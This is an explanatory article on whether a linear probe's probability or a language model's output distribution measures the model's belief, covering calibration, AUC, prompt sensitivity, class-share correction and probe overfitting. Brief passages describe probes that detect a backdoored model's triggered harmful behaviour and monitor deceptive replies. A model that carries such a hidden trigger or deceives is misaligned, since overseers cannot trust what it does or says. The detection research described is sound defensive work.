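# Probe probabilities and a language model's own output distribution

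## Hidden states, output probabilities and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. To find out what information the activations carry, researchers often train a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict something from them. Most probes also output a probability, so a single question can produce one probability from the model and another from the probe, and the two can disagree.

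Suppose a model is asked "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and gives "yes" a 90% probability of being the next word, while a probe on the activations from the same run gives "yes" 30%. Which number, if either, is the model's degree of belief that Sydney is the capital?

The literature contains both answers and also a third. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) glosses the most probable next token as the one the model "believes" ought to follow. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, go the other way: they define a quantity for the probability that a model assigns to a statement's being true, and then take its value from a probe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a "latent belief" from a large number of a model's responses, and compares it with the probability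 the model states when someone simply asks for one. (For the best models, that one stated number recovers over 90% of the latent belief's predictive performance.)

Gaps as wide as the one in the Sydney case do occur. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 80 yes/no questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, such as by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' own yes/no probabilities favoured the answer that the prompt supports on 35% to 53% of the questions, which is roughly chance. A probe on the hidden states from the same runs picked that answer on at least 96.9% of the questions for every model.

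### From text to a next-word distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}$$

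The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "capital" can reflect the "Sydney" a few tokens before it. The feed-forward step transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. In a mid-sized model, it holds a few thousand unlabeled numbers.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for every item in the vocabulary. The result is one score per item, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole last stage in a line:

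$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here $h_L$ is the last hidden state, LN is the rescaling (layer normalisation) and $W_U$ is the unembedding. If "yes" has a logit of 2.2, "no" has a logit of 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "yes" is $e^{2.2}/(e^{2.2}+1)$, or about 90%. The difference between the two logits, 2.2, is the margin. To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input, and runs the model again.

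The 90% is the probability that the next word is "yes". Training on ordinary text pushes this probability towards the frequency of "yes" after such questions, and many people mistakenly think Sydney is the capital.

### Probes and where they came from

A probe is any function outside this normal computation that maps hidden states to a prediction. Learned probes have parameters that a researcher fits to data. The commonest kind is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds everything up with a constant, and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

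$$q(\text{label} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A sum of −0.85 becomes a probability of 30%. Analytic probes don't need to be fitted, because they reuse the model's own weights. The best known is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer's hidden state.

The two quantities, $p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text})$ and $q(\text{label} \mid h)$, may range over different things. The first covers the vocabulary. The second covers whatever labels the researcher chose, and the label "yes" could mean that Sydney is the capital, or that the model will end up answering yes after some reasoning. The two probabilities can also be computed from different text. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) obtained the model's probability for an answer from a prompt containing only the question, but computed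 the probe's probability of "correct" from hidden states for the question and a candidate answer together. If the probe's label is whether the answer is true, an output probability of 90% and a probe probability of 30% need not contradict each other, just as someone watching a quiz show can be 90% sure that the contestant will say Sydney and still think that answer is wrong.

This mismatch hardly arose in the work that gave probes their name. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied networks that sort images into classes. They attached a linear classifier to each layer to predict the same classes as the network itself. They trained these classifiers without changing the network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input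 to 31% at the last block. Alain and Bengio took this as a measure of how easily a straight boundary separates the classes at each layer, and made no claim about what the network believed. They noted that the labels could be anything, so a probe can be used more generally to test whether some part of a model contains information about a given factor.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing in language research to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Work on the hidden states of translation systems followed in 2016, and then studies of vectors for whole sentences. These early studies probed for properties such as part of speech, tense and sentence length, and researchers had little temptation to call a probe's 80% for "noun" the model's opinion. That changed when researchers began probing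 for whether statements are true. Liu and colleagues describe a model that gave high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe on its hidden states favoured "no". They also report that several earlier studies had likened such cases to deception.

### Calibration, AUC and KL divergence

Both probabilities can be scored on calibration. A source of probabilities is calibrated if they match observed frequencies, or $P(Y=y \mid \hat p = p) = p$ (*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, 2019). Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 70% to each of 100 claims. It is calibrated at that level if 70 of them are true, and overconfident by 20 points if only 50 are.

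Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes this in one number, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses it as its main measure. ECE groups predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between average probability and actual frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. Suppose 60 claims have a stated probability of 90% and 45 of them are true, a gap of 0.15, while 40 claims have a stated probability of 60% and 22 are true, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the gaps are weighted because bins hold different numbers of predictions, and without weights a nearly empty bin would count as much as a full one.

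A probe can have a low ECE without being able to tell true claims from false ones. If half of all claims are true, a probe that always answers 50% has an ECE of zero. AUC measures how well a probe separates the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so the probe that always answers 50% has an AUC of 0.5. If two true claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true claim scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUC is 0.75.

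AUC, by contrast, depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Dividing all four scores by ten leaves it at 0.75, although the scores are now far too low as probabilities. AUC can also be computed from scores that are not probabilities at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Projecting the hidden state onto a single direction identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99, even though the projection is a length, not a probability. A high AUC therefore does not show that a probe's 30% can be read as a 30% chance.

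KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, not whether either is accurate. In bits, it is $\sum_i P_i \log_2 (P_i/Q_i)$. For $P$ = (90%, 10%) and $Q$ = (30%, 70%), it is 0.9 × 1.58 − 0.1 × 2.81, or about 1.15 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 1.49, so the order matters. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is 1.44 bits.) Both distributions must also cover the same outcomes, so KL divergence can't compare the probability that the next word is "yes" with the probability that "Sydney is the capital" is true, unless someone first decides to treat the two as one outcome.

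### Three claims inside "belief"

Calling the probe's 30% the model's belief implies three claims: that the hidden states contain decodable information about the answer, that the model uses this information, and that the number is the model's own credence, meaning its degree of belief expressed as a probability. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Decodability is the weakest of them and the one that probing directly tests. A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through a network with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Ding and Zhang therefore say that a hidden state "encodes" an answer only if the probe is accurate, its prediction flips when a minimal change to the question flips the correct answer, and control probes of the same form stay at chance.

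A probe that is right where the model is wrong is also easy to overread, because the model's output probabilities may contain the same information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) construct a toy model that always picks the first of two answers, with a logit of 0. The second answer's logit is −1 when that answer is correct and −2 when it is not. A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of the model's errors, but the output probabilities also distinguish the two cases, since the second answer gets 27% when it is correct and 12% when it is not.

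To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to intervene on that information and check whether the output changes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth on the harder versions of the task), but erasing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the one matching opening bracket cut accuracy on long-range pairs by 97 percentage points. Further interventions showed that the depth directions do take part in the computation that steers attention, so depth can't be called unused. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that a model may hold the same information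 in several places, so an erasure that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

Truth probes on larger models tend to rely only partly on features that drive the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 candidate features and ranked them twice, by their alignment with a truth probe and by their influence on the model's margin between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe relied on some features that drive the answer and many more that barely affect it.

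Calibration does not show that a probability is the model's credence. Suppose the model gives "yes" 90% on each of 100 questions, and "yes" is correct for 90 of them. A probe gives "yes" 30% on ten of these questions, where it is correct for three, and about 97% on the other ninety, where it is correct for 87. Both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 60 points on ten questions. The probe is the better guide to geography because it sorts the questions more finely, but this advantage belongs to the probe and the hidden states together. A researcher could also refit the probe on other data and get 45% for Sydney without changing the model's weights, and it would be odd to say that the model's credence had changed.

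There is a better case for calling the 90% the model's own probability, since the model's weights produce it and the next word depends on it. But it is the probability of a word, and a model that imitates a common mistake will put 90% on "yes" regardless of what its hidden states contain about Canberra.

Dies and colleagues use a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, and interpret its verdicts as the model's belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. With three classes, a statement can count as believed with a probe probability just above one third. They do have behavioural evidence for this interpretation. They used the probe to estimate how stable each belief is alongside the other statements that the model does not reject, then argued with the models over repeated turns. Among beliefs with matched probe probabilities, the less stable ones changed more on average in 83.3%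 of the combinations of model and subject. This result links the probe's outputs to the models' behaviour, which accuracy and calibration cannot do. But an outside forecaster who predicted the model's behaviour well would pass the same test, and philosophers generally require more of a belief than that it helps others predict the believer's behaviour.

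## What counts as a model's own output distribution

The 90% in the Sydney example was easy to define because "yes" and "no" shared nearly all the probability. Often they don't. Suppose a model answering a yes/no question gives "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.25, and the remaining 0.30 goes to openings such as "It" or "Well". The raw probability of "Yes" is 30%, but much of the rest belongs to replies whose first word doesn't settle the matter. Researchers therefore usually keep only the answer tokens and rescale them to sum to one. The result depends on which tokens they keep, and on a setting called the temperature:

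| Reading | Calculation | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone, not rescaled | 0.30 | 30% |
| "Yes" against "No" | 0.30 / 0.55 | 55% |
| "Yes" and "yes" against "No" | 0.45 / 0.70 | 64% |
| "Yes" against "No", temperature halved | 0.30² / (0.30² + 0.25²) | 59% |

A program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the margin between the logits for "Yes" and "No", which has the same effect as squaring their probabilities and rescaling. People lower the temperature to make a model's text less random, which doesn't change the weights. The merged figure happens to stay at 64% because the sharpening also shrinks the share of the less likely "yes". A temperature of 1 is the natural reference point because pretraining scores the distribution at that temperature, but no similar argument settles which spellings to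 count.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, write that "An LLM has no single probability for an answer." They combine the probabilities of all spellings of "yes" and of "no" among the 100 most likely tokens, rescale the two totals to sum to 1, and record how much probability those spellings had before rescaling. In the example, that was 0.70. If it were 0.02, the rescaled 64% would be based on only 2% of the model's probability.

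They then checked whether the rescaled numbers behave like probabilities of a claim. For 160 items, each with three possible labels, they asked Qwen3.8-27B whether the label was X and, in a separate prompt, whether it was not X. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to one, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of the 480 pairs "no" was more probable than "yes" both times. The softmax makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" consistent within one prompt, but nothing makes them consistent across two prompts. When the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers, the average error fell to 0.122. So a rescaled 64% for "yes" is hard to read as a 64% credence in the claim, since asking about the claim's negation may imply a quite different credence.

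### Longer answers and repeated samples

Many answers run to more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The probability of an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of its token probabilities. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66 and twenty give 0.12, so long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. The common remedy is to take the $n$th root of the product, which gives 0.9 in both cases. This length-normalised score is useful for comparing answers, but it is not a probability, because the scores of all possible answers needn't sum to one.

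It is also unclear which tokens to include when a model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared scores from the final answer's tokens alone with scores averaged over the full text, including the reasoning. They tested five open models on three sets of maths problems. The answer-only scores were badly overconfident, because a model can assign a very high probability to a wrong answer that follows from its faulty reasoning. The full-text scores had a lower calibration error for every pairing of model and problem set, although some of the differences were within the margin of uncertainty.

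A model can also divide probability among synonyms. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a medical prompt after which "urgent review" has probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" has 0.15. When the prompt is reworded with the same information, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of an urgent verdict remains 0.60.

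An answer can be worded in too many ways to list them all and add up their probabilities, but repeated sampling can estimate the sum. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. With 50 samples, an estimate of a true share of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. For one-token answers, the sampled share approaches the softmax probability as the number of samples grows.

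When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the token probability of an answer can differ from the answer's frequency across runs, even with the same weights and question. The token probability is conditional on the reasoning in one run, whereas the frequency averages over the reasoning in all runs. For example, one run may lead to an answer with a token probability of 99%, while another leads just as firmly to a different answer. If 60% of runs end at the first answer, its frequency is about 60%, even though its token probability is at least 99% in each of those runs.

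The remaining candidate is a probability that the model states in words, such as "I'm 70% sure". It describes the claim, whereas a token probability describes the reply. But "70" is also sampled from the next-token distribution, so a second run may produce "80". Dixon points out that such a number may reflect rounding or habits of following instructions.

### Estimating text and choosing a response

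Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, trace much of the confusion to two tasks that look alike: distribution estimation, which means learning how often each continuation occurs, and response prediction, which means returning one output that scores well. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that has learned perfectly from faithful reports of its tosses gives "heads" a probability of 70%. But someone who must call the next toss and wants to be right as often as possible should always say heads, which succeeds 70% of the time. Saying heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest succeeds only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. An ideal response predictor with the same information about the coin therefore gives "heads" a probability of 100%.

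Even the estimator gets the coin's probabilities right only if people report tosses faithfully, and in ordinary text people are selective about what they mention. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Training moves a model from one task towards the other. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For any given context, this average is lowest when each token's probability equals its frequency in that context. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this loss but replaces general text with instructions and good responses, so the target becomes the frequencies among those responses. Preference tuning instead rewards individual replies, and the average reward is highest when all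 the probability is on the best one.

In practice trainers add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If that penalty is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence (in nats) from the earlier distribution $p_0$, the optimum is

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $r(y)$ is the expected reward of reply $y$. Suppose a model starts at 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no", that these are also the chances of each being right, and that a right answer earns one point. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the optimum gives "yes" 69%. With $\lambda = 0.05$ it gives "yes" 99%. The evidence about the question is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from a setting that the trainer chose.

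Measurements on real models broadly fit this account. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models (which have had only pretraining) with their instruction-tuned versions on four-option exam questions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised the error by another 2.7 points. In the worst case, Gemma 3 4B, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the stages of tuning separately in one family of models and found that the model stayed fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning on example responses, but not after further tuning on preferences.

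They also propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated over meanings even though their training scores only tokens. Suppose a model puts 70% on its most likely answer in a certain class of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from that answer whenever the 70% comes up would lower the training loss, and a well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement. To make the shift, though, the model must be able to predict its own distribution over answers before writing the first word. It often can't do this on hard maths with written reasoning, where even the base models were miscalibrated.

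In a position paper for ICML 2026, Wagner and Abend argue that researchers who want the probability of an event should ask the model to write it down rather than infer it from token probabilities. The abstract in the conference listing calls such stated probabilities "the only theoretically sound method", but the full paper exempts estimators trained separately for the purpose. A probe trained to predict truth could be one of these.

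They argue that a model that has learned to give its best guess should give it with a probability higher than the chance that the guess is right. They therefore don't consider overconfident token probabilities in tuned models a calibration failure, and they call it a category error to expect the two probabilities to match. They apply this argument to Liu and colleagues' comparison of output probabilities with truth probes, which they read as assuming that the probability of a response should equal the probability that it is correct.

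That criticism seems right but limited, because the theory describes a model whose tuning has run to completion, and real models stop short of that. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models were underconfident on grade-school maths with written reasoning. The most common answer was nearly always correct, but the models gave other answers more often than its accuracy warranted. A model that had fully become a predictor would give the most common answer every time.

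Stated probabilities are also often poorly calibrated in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each of four answer options in turn and measured their confidence that it was correct, once by asking for a percentage and once from the probability of the token "true". For all six tuned models in the chat format, the written percentages had the higher calibration error (0.68 against 0.19 for Qwen3 30B). Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but argue that better training can fix this limitation of current models, whereas the objective behind token probabilities is unsuited to measuring confidence. Whether training can fix it depends on the reward, because writing "70%" is the best response only if the reward scores the number for accuracy. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the reward models used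 for tuning often gave higher scores to confident responses whether or not they were correct.

### The same answer in a different prompt

Even when a researcher has chosen one kind of probability, its value can change a lot with the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took short answers that five tuned models had given to questions from four datasets. They changed only the text before each answer and recomputed the answer's length-normalised token probability, while holding fixed the answer, the model's stated confidence in it, and the verdict on whether it was right.

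The average was 0.149 after the bare question and the word "Answer:", and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. With the bare question, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. With the original prompt, the same models looked overconfident on the same answers in all 20. Most of the change came from the instruction, and the position where the answer began mattered little. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so it gives a short reply such as "Canberra" a low probability even when it can answer the question well.

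The prompt also changed how the scores ranked the answers, which a researcher can't correct by rescaling. The token probabilities' AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the stated confidence had an AUC of 0.702. Whether token probabilities or stated ones appear to be the better guide can therefore depend on the prompt. In 8 of the 20 pairings, the measure with the higher AUC changed, and the shift exceeded the statistical uncertainty. When the models instead chose a lettered option, the difference between the two AUCs changed by only 0.043 on average, and the same measure always stayed ahead. The problem may therefore be smaller for yes/no questions, although Li and colleagues' negated pairs suggest that a fixed set of answers doesn't remove it.

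Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer was in the model's turn, the stated percentage was about 18 points higher on average, and the probability of "true" was 16 points higher. Kim and Kang found that rewriting a correct answer in its more usual form raised stated confidence by 11 points. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal et al., 2026) reports that earlier, independent events improperly influence the probabilities implied by a model's text completions.

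Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral, and recommend measuring confidence with the prompt that people will use in practice. The equivalent for a probe comparison is to take the output probability from the same run that supplied the hidden states. This at least rules out a difference in prompts as the explanation for any disagreement.

### A belief inferred from many responses

If every measurement depends on its prompt, one option is to take many measurements and look for what they have in common. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* does this with nine models and 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average. Each model answered 16 prompts per case: one for a numerical probability,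 two for a rough likelihood, and 13 for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient, whether to accept a bet at given odds, or what to do if a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm.

The method assumes that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the latent belief, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. Given $z$, the responses are independent of each other, and the chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ is

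$$\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}\right), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squashing function that logistic regression uses. A higher belief can therefore only make a "yes" more likely. The stated probability varies randomly around $z$. After fitting $\alpha_j$, $\beta_j$ and the other parameters on one set of cases, the method takes new cases, infers $z$ from some of the responses, and predicts the rest.

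For the strongest models, the predictions rank held-out responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a second hidden number does not noticeably improve them. The figure of over 90% for a single stated probability is its improvement over guessing divided by that of the full set of other responses. For example, if the full set ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 87%, the ratio is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. In weak models, the latent belief predicts responses less accurately, and a single stated probability recovers a much smaller share of the improvement over guessing.

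This is good evidence that a strong model's stated probability is informative about what else the model will say and do in the same case. It is weaker evidence that the probability is the right size, since these scores, like AUC, depend only on ranking. Comparing the stated probabilities with $z$ also can't show whether they are all too high or too low, because the method uses them to set the scale of $z$.

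The decisions provide a better check. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%, and others implied the same cut-offs through bets or costs. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined closely, switched its decision at a value of $z$ close to the cut-off under all three wordings. When it stated 20%, it therefore acted roughly as if the probability were 20%. Weaker models switched further from the cut-off, and their switching point changed with the wording and was often higher for bets, so the same stated probability could lead to different decisions. This check does not test whether the beliefs are accurate, since a model could act in perfect agreement with its stated probability about a patient's kidneys even if that probability were wrong.

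The study also doesn't compare stated probabilities with token probabilities or hidden states, so it can't show that either is a worse measure of the same belief. Each prompt also required the model to reason in writing before it answered. To measure the effect of this reasoning, the researchers had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. A stated probability therefore depends partly on the reasoning written before it, and it may differ from what a probe finds in the hidden states at the end of the question only because that reasoning changed the answer.

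## How a trained probe arrives at a probability

The Sydney probe's 30% goes back to a set of statements that a researcher labelled true or false. To train a logistic probe, the researcher runs the model on each statement, saves a hidden state, and looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that make the labels as probable as possible. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) takes the hidden state at each sentence's last token and minimises

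$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log q_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad q_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state for sentence $i$, $y_i$ is its label (1 or 0), and the term with $\alpha$ penalises large weights.

Suppose there is no penalty, and 100 training statements have exactly the same hidden state, 70 of them true. The probe must give all of them the same probability $q$, so their average loss is $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$. Its slope is zero at $q=0.7$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. At $q=0.9$ the loss would be 0.76. The probe therefore minimizes the loss by outputting the label's frequency among training statements with that hidden state. The same kind of loss pushes a language model towards word frequencies during pretraining, but it pushes the probe towards the frequencies of the researcher's labels.

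Two different statements almost never share a hidden state. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, so the frequency of truth given its exact hidden state is zero. The probe outputs 30% because it reduces the thousands of numbers in the hidden state to one score, $w\cdot h+b$, and gives every statement with the same score the same probability. The 30% means roughly that 30% of the training statements with scores near −0.85 were true, and those statements might be about chemistry or football. A probe on another layer would group the Sydney statement with different statements and could give it a different probability.

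Even this is only approximate, because the true frequencies may not follow the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. But after fitting, the average probability over the training set always equals the share of positive labels, since otherwise changing $b$ would lower the loss.

The model's own output probabilities appear nowhere in this objective. A researcher could delete the unembedding after saving the hidden states and would still get the same probe. The probability refers to the model's output only if the labels do, as with lenses trained on the model's own predictions. (Unsupervised truth probes, which need no labels, use other objectives.)

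### Class shares and the size of the weights

Because the probe estimates a frequency in the training set, its probabilities depend on how common each label was there. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect deceptive replies, using 500 deceptive and 500 honest ones. A certain score occurs in 40% of deceptive replies and 10% of honest ones. In real use, only 10% of replies are deceptive, but the score is as common within each class as before:

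| Setting | Deceptive replies with this score | Honest replies with this score | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, 500 of each | 200 | 50 | 200/250 = 80% |
| Real use, 100 deceptive and 900 honest | 40 | 90 | 40/130 = 31% |

The probe outputs 80% in both settings, although 31% is the right figure in the second. Neither the model nor its hidden state for any given reply has changed. In terms of odds, if $\pi$ is the share of positives in training and $\pi'$ the share in use, the corrected probability $q'$ satisfies

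$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 9. For a logistic probe, this means subtracting 2.2 from $b$ and leaving the weights unchanged.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls this situation prior shift, meaning that the class shares change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Better training doesn't remove the problem. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which even the best possible classifier, calibrated on balanced classes, needs correcting when one class grows to 80% of cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the adjustment for any pair of class shares. The adjustment fails if the inputs within a class also change, for instance if the training lies were about capital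 cities and the real ones are about money.

Researchers often choose the proportion of each class in a training set for convenience. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) considers monitoring for rare misbehaviour, where a researcher may have only one to ten positive examples. In that setting, training on many negatives worked better on average than training on equal numbers of each class. Adding negatives is a sensible way to get a good ranking, but it also lowers the probabilities the probe assigns to the positive class. Evidence that gives a probability of 80% after training on a balanced set gives about 4% after training on a set with a hundred negatives for every positive.

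The size of the weights also affects the probability. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every score, so a score of 1, which gives a probability of 73%, becomes 2, which gives 88%. Sydney's score goes from −0.85 to −1.7, and its probability falls from 30% to 15%. The ranking of the cases doesn't change, and each case stays on the same side of 50%, so AUC and accuracy stay the same.

### Too many dimensions, too few examples

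The training data are supposed to determine the size of the weights. If many labels contradict the probe's ranking, large weights raise the training loss sharply, because confident mistakes add the most to it. But a probe with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in the training set. Its ranking then contradicts fewer labels there than it will on new cases, so the weights come out too large.

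Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, measured this on simulated data whose true weights they had chosen. With 4,000 examples and 800 features, the fitted weights were centred on about 1.5 times the true ones. That inflation alone turns a true probability of 90% into 96%. At ten examples per feature, the weights were still about 17% too large, although common rules of thumb treat five per feature as reasonably safe.

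Many probes are trained on fewer examples than the hidden state has dimensions. A hidden state might hold 4,096 numbers, and a researcher might have 1,000 labelled statements. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate the two training classes perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no best set of weights, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always makes every correct label more probable and pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. This can happen even when the labels are random. In Sur and Candès's setting, coin-flip labels become separable once there are fewer than two examples per dimension, which for 4,096 dimensions means fewer than about 8,200 statements. A probability of 97% from such a probe may depend more on the penalty, or on when the optimiser stopped, than on the statement.

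More data reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that, without a penalty, probabilities above 50% are too high even when the logistic model is exactly right and examples far outnumber dimensions. The excess is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. It arises partly because the fitted weights are too large and partly because they point in a slightly wrong direction. The error in direction adds noise to the score, and cases with extreme noisy scores tend to have less extreme true probabilities. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, but Bai and colleagues saw the same overconfidence when they classified 25,000 real images using 3,072 features each.

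The penalty $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$ counteracts this by shrinking the weights, which pulls all the probabilities towards the share of positives in the training set. The probe is overconfident if $\alpha$ is too small and underconfident if it is too large. Bai and colleagues note that the best penalty may differ for accuracy and calibration, so tuning for accuracy can leave the probabilities miscalibrated. Keeping the probe simple also helps. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 examples per subject area to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Logistic regression was the best calibrated, and small neural networks had substantially higher calibration error in every area, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting.

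A researcher can also correct the probabilities afterwards. Platt scaling uses a second set of labelled examples to fit two numbers, $a$ and $c$, that turn each score $s$ into $as+c$. An $a$ of 0.5 would undo the doubling above, and $c$ can absorb a change in class shares. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never decreases. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes were good at ranking correct medical statements above incorrect ones, but their raw calibration error averaged 0.341 over 16 combinations of model and style of language. Platt scaling cut this to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234, probably because the more flexible method overfitted the small calibration set. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations remained above 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration.

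The same experiments show that a raw probe probability can mean little by itself. For one model, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, depending on the style of language. A probe probability of 50% could therefore be well above the cutoff for "correct" in one style and well below it in another.

### Two reasons for an answer of 50%

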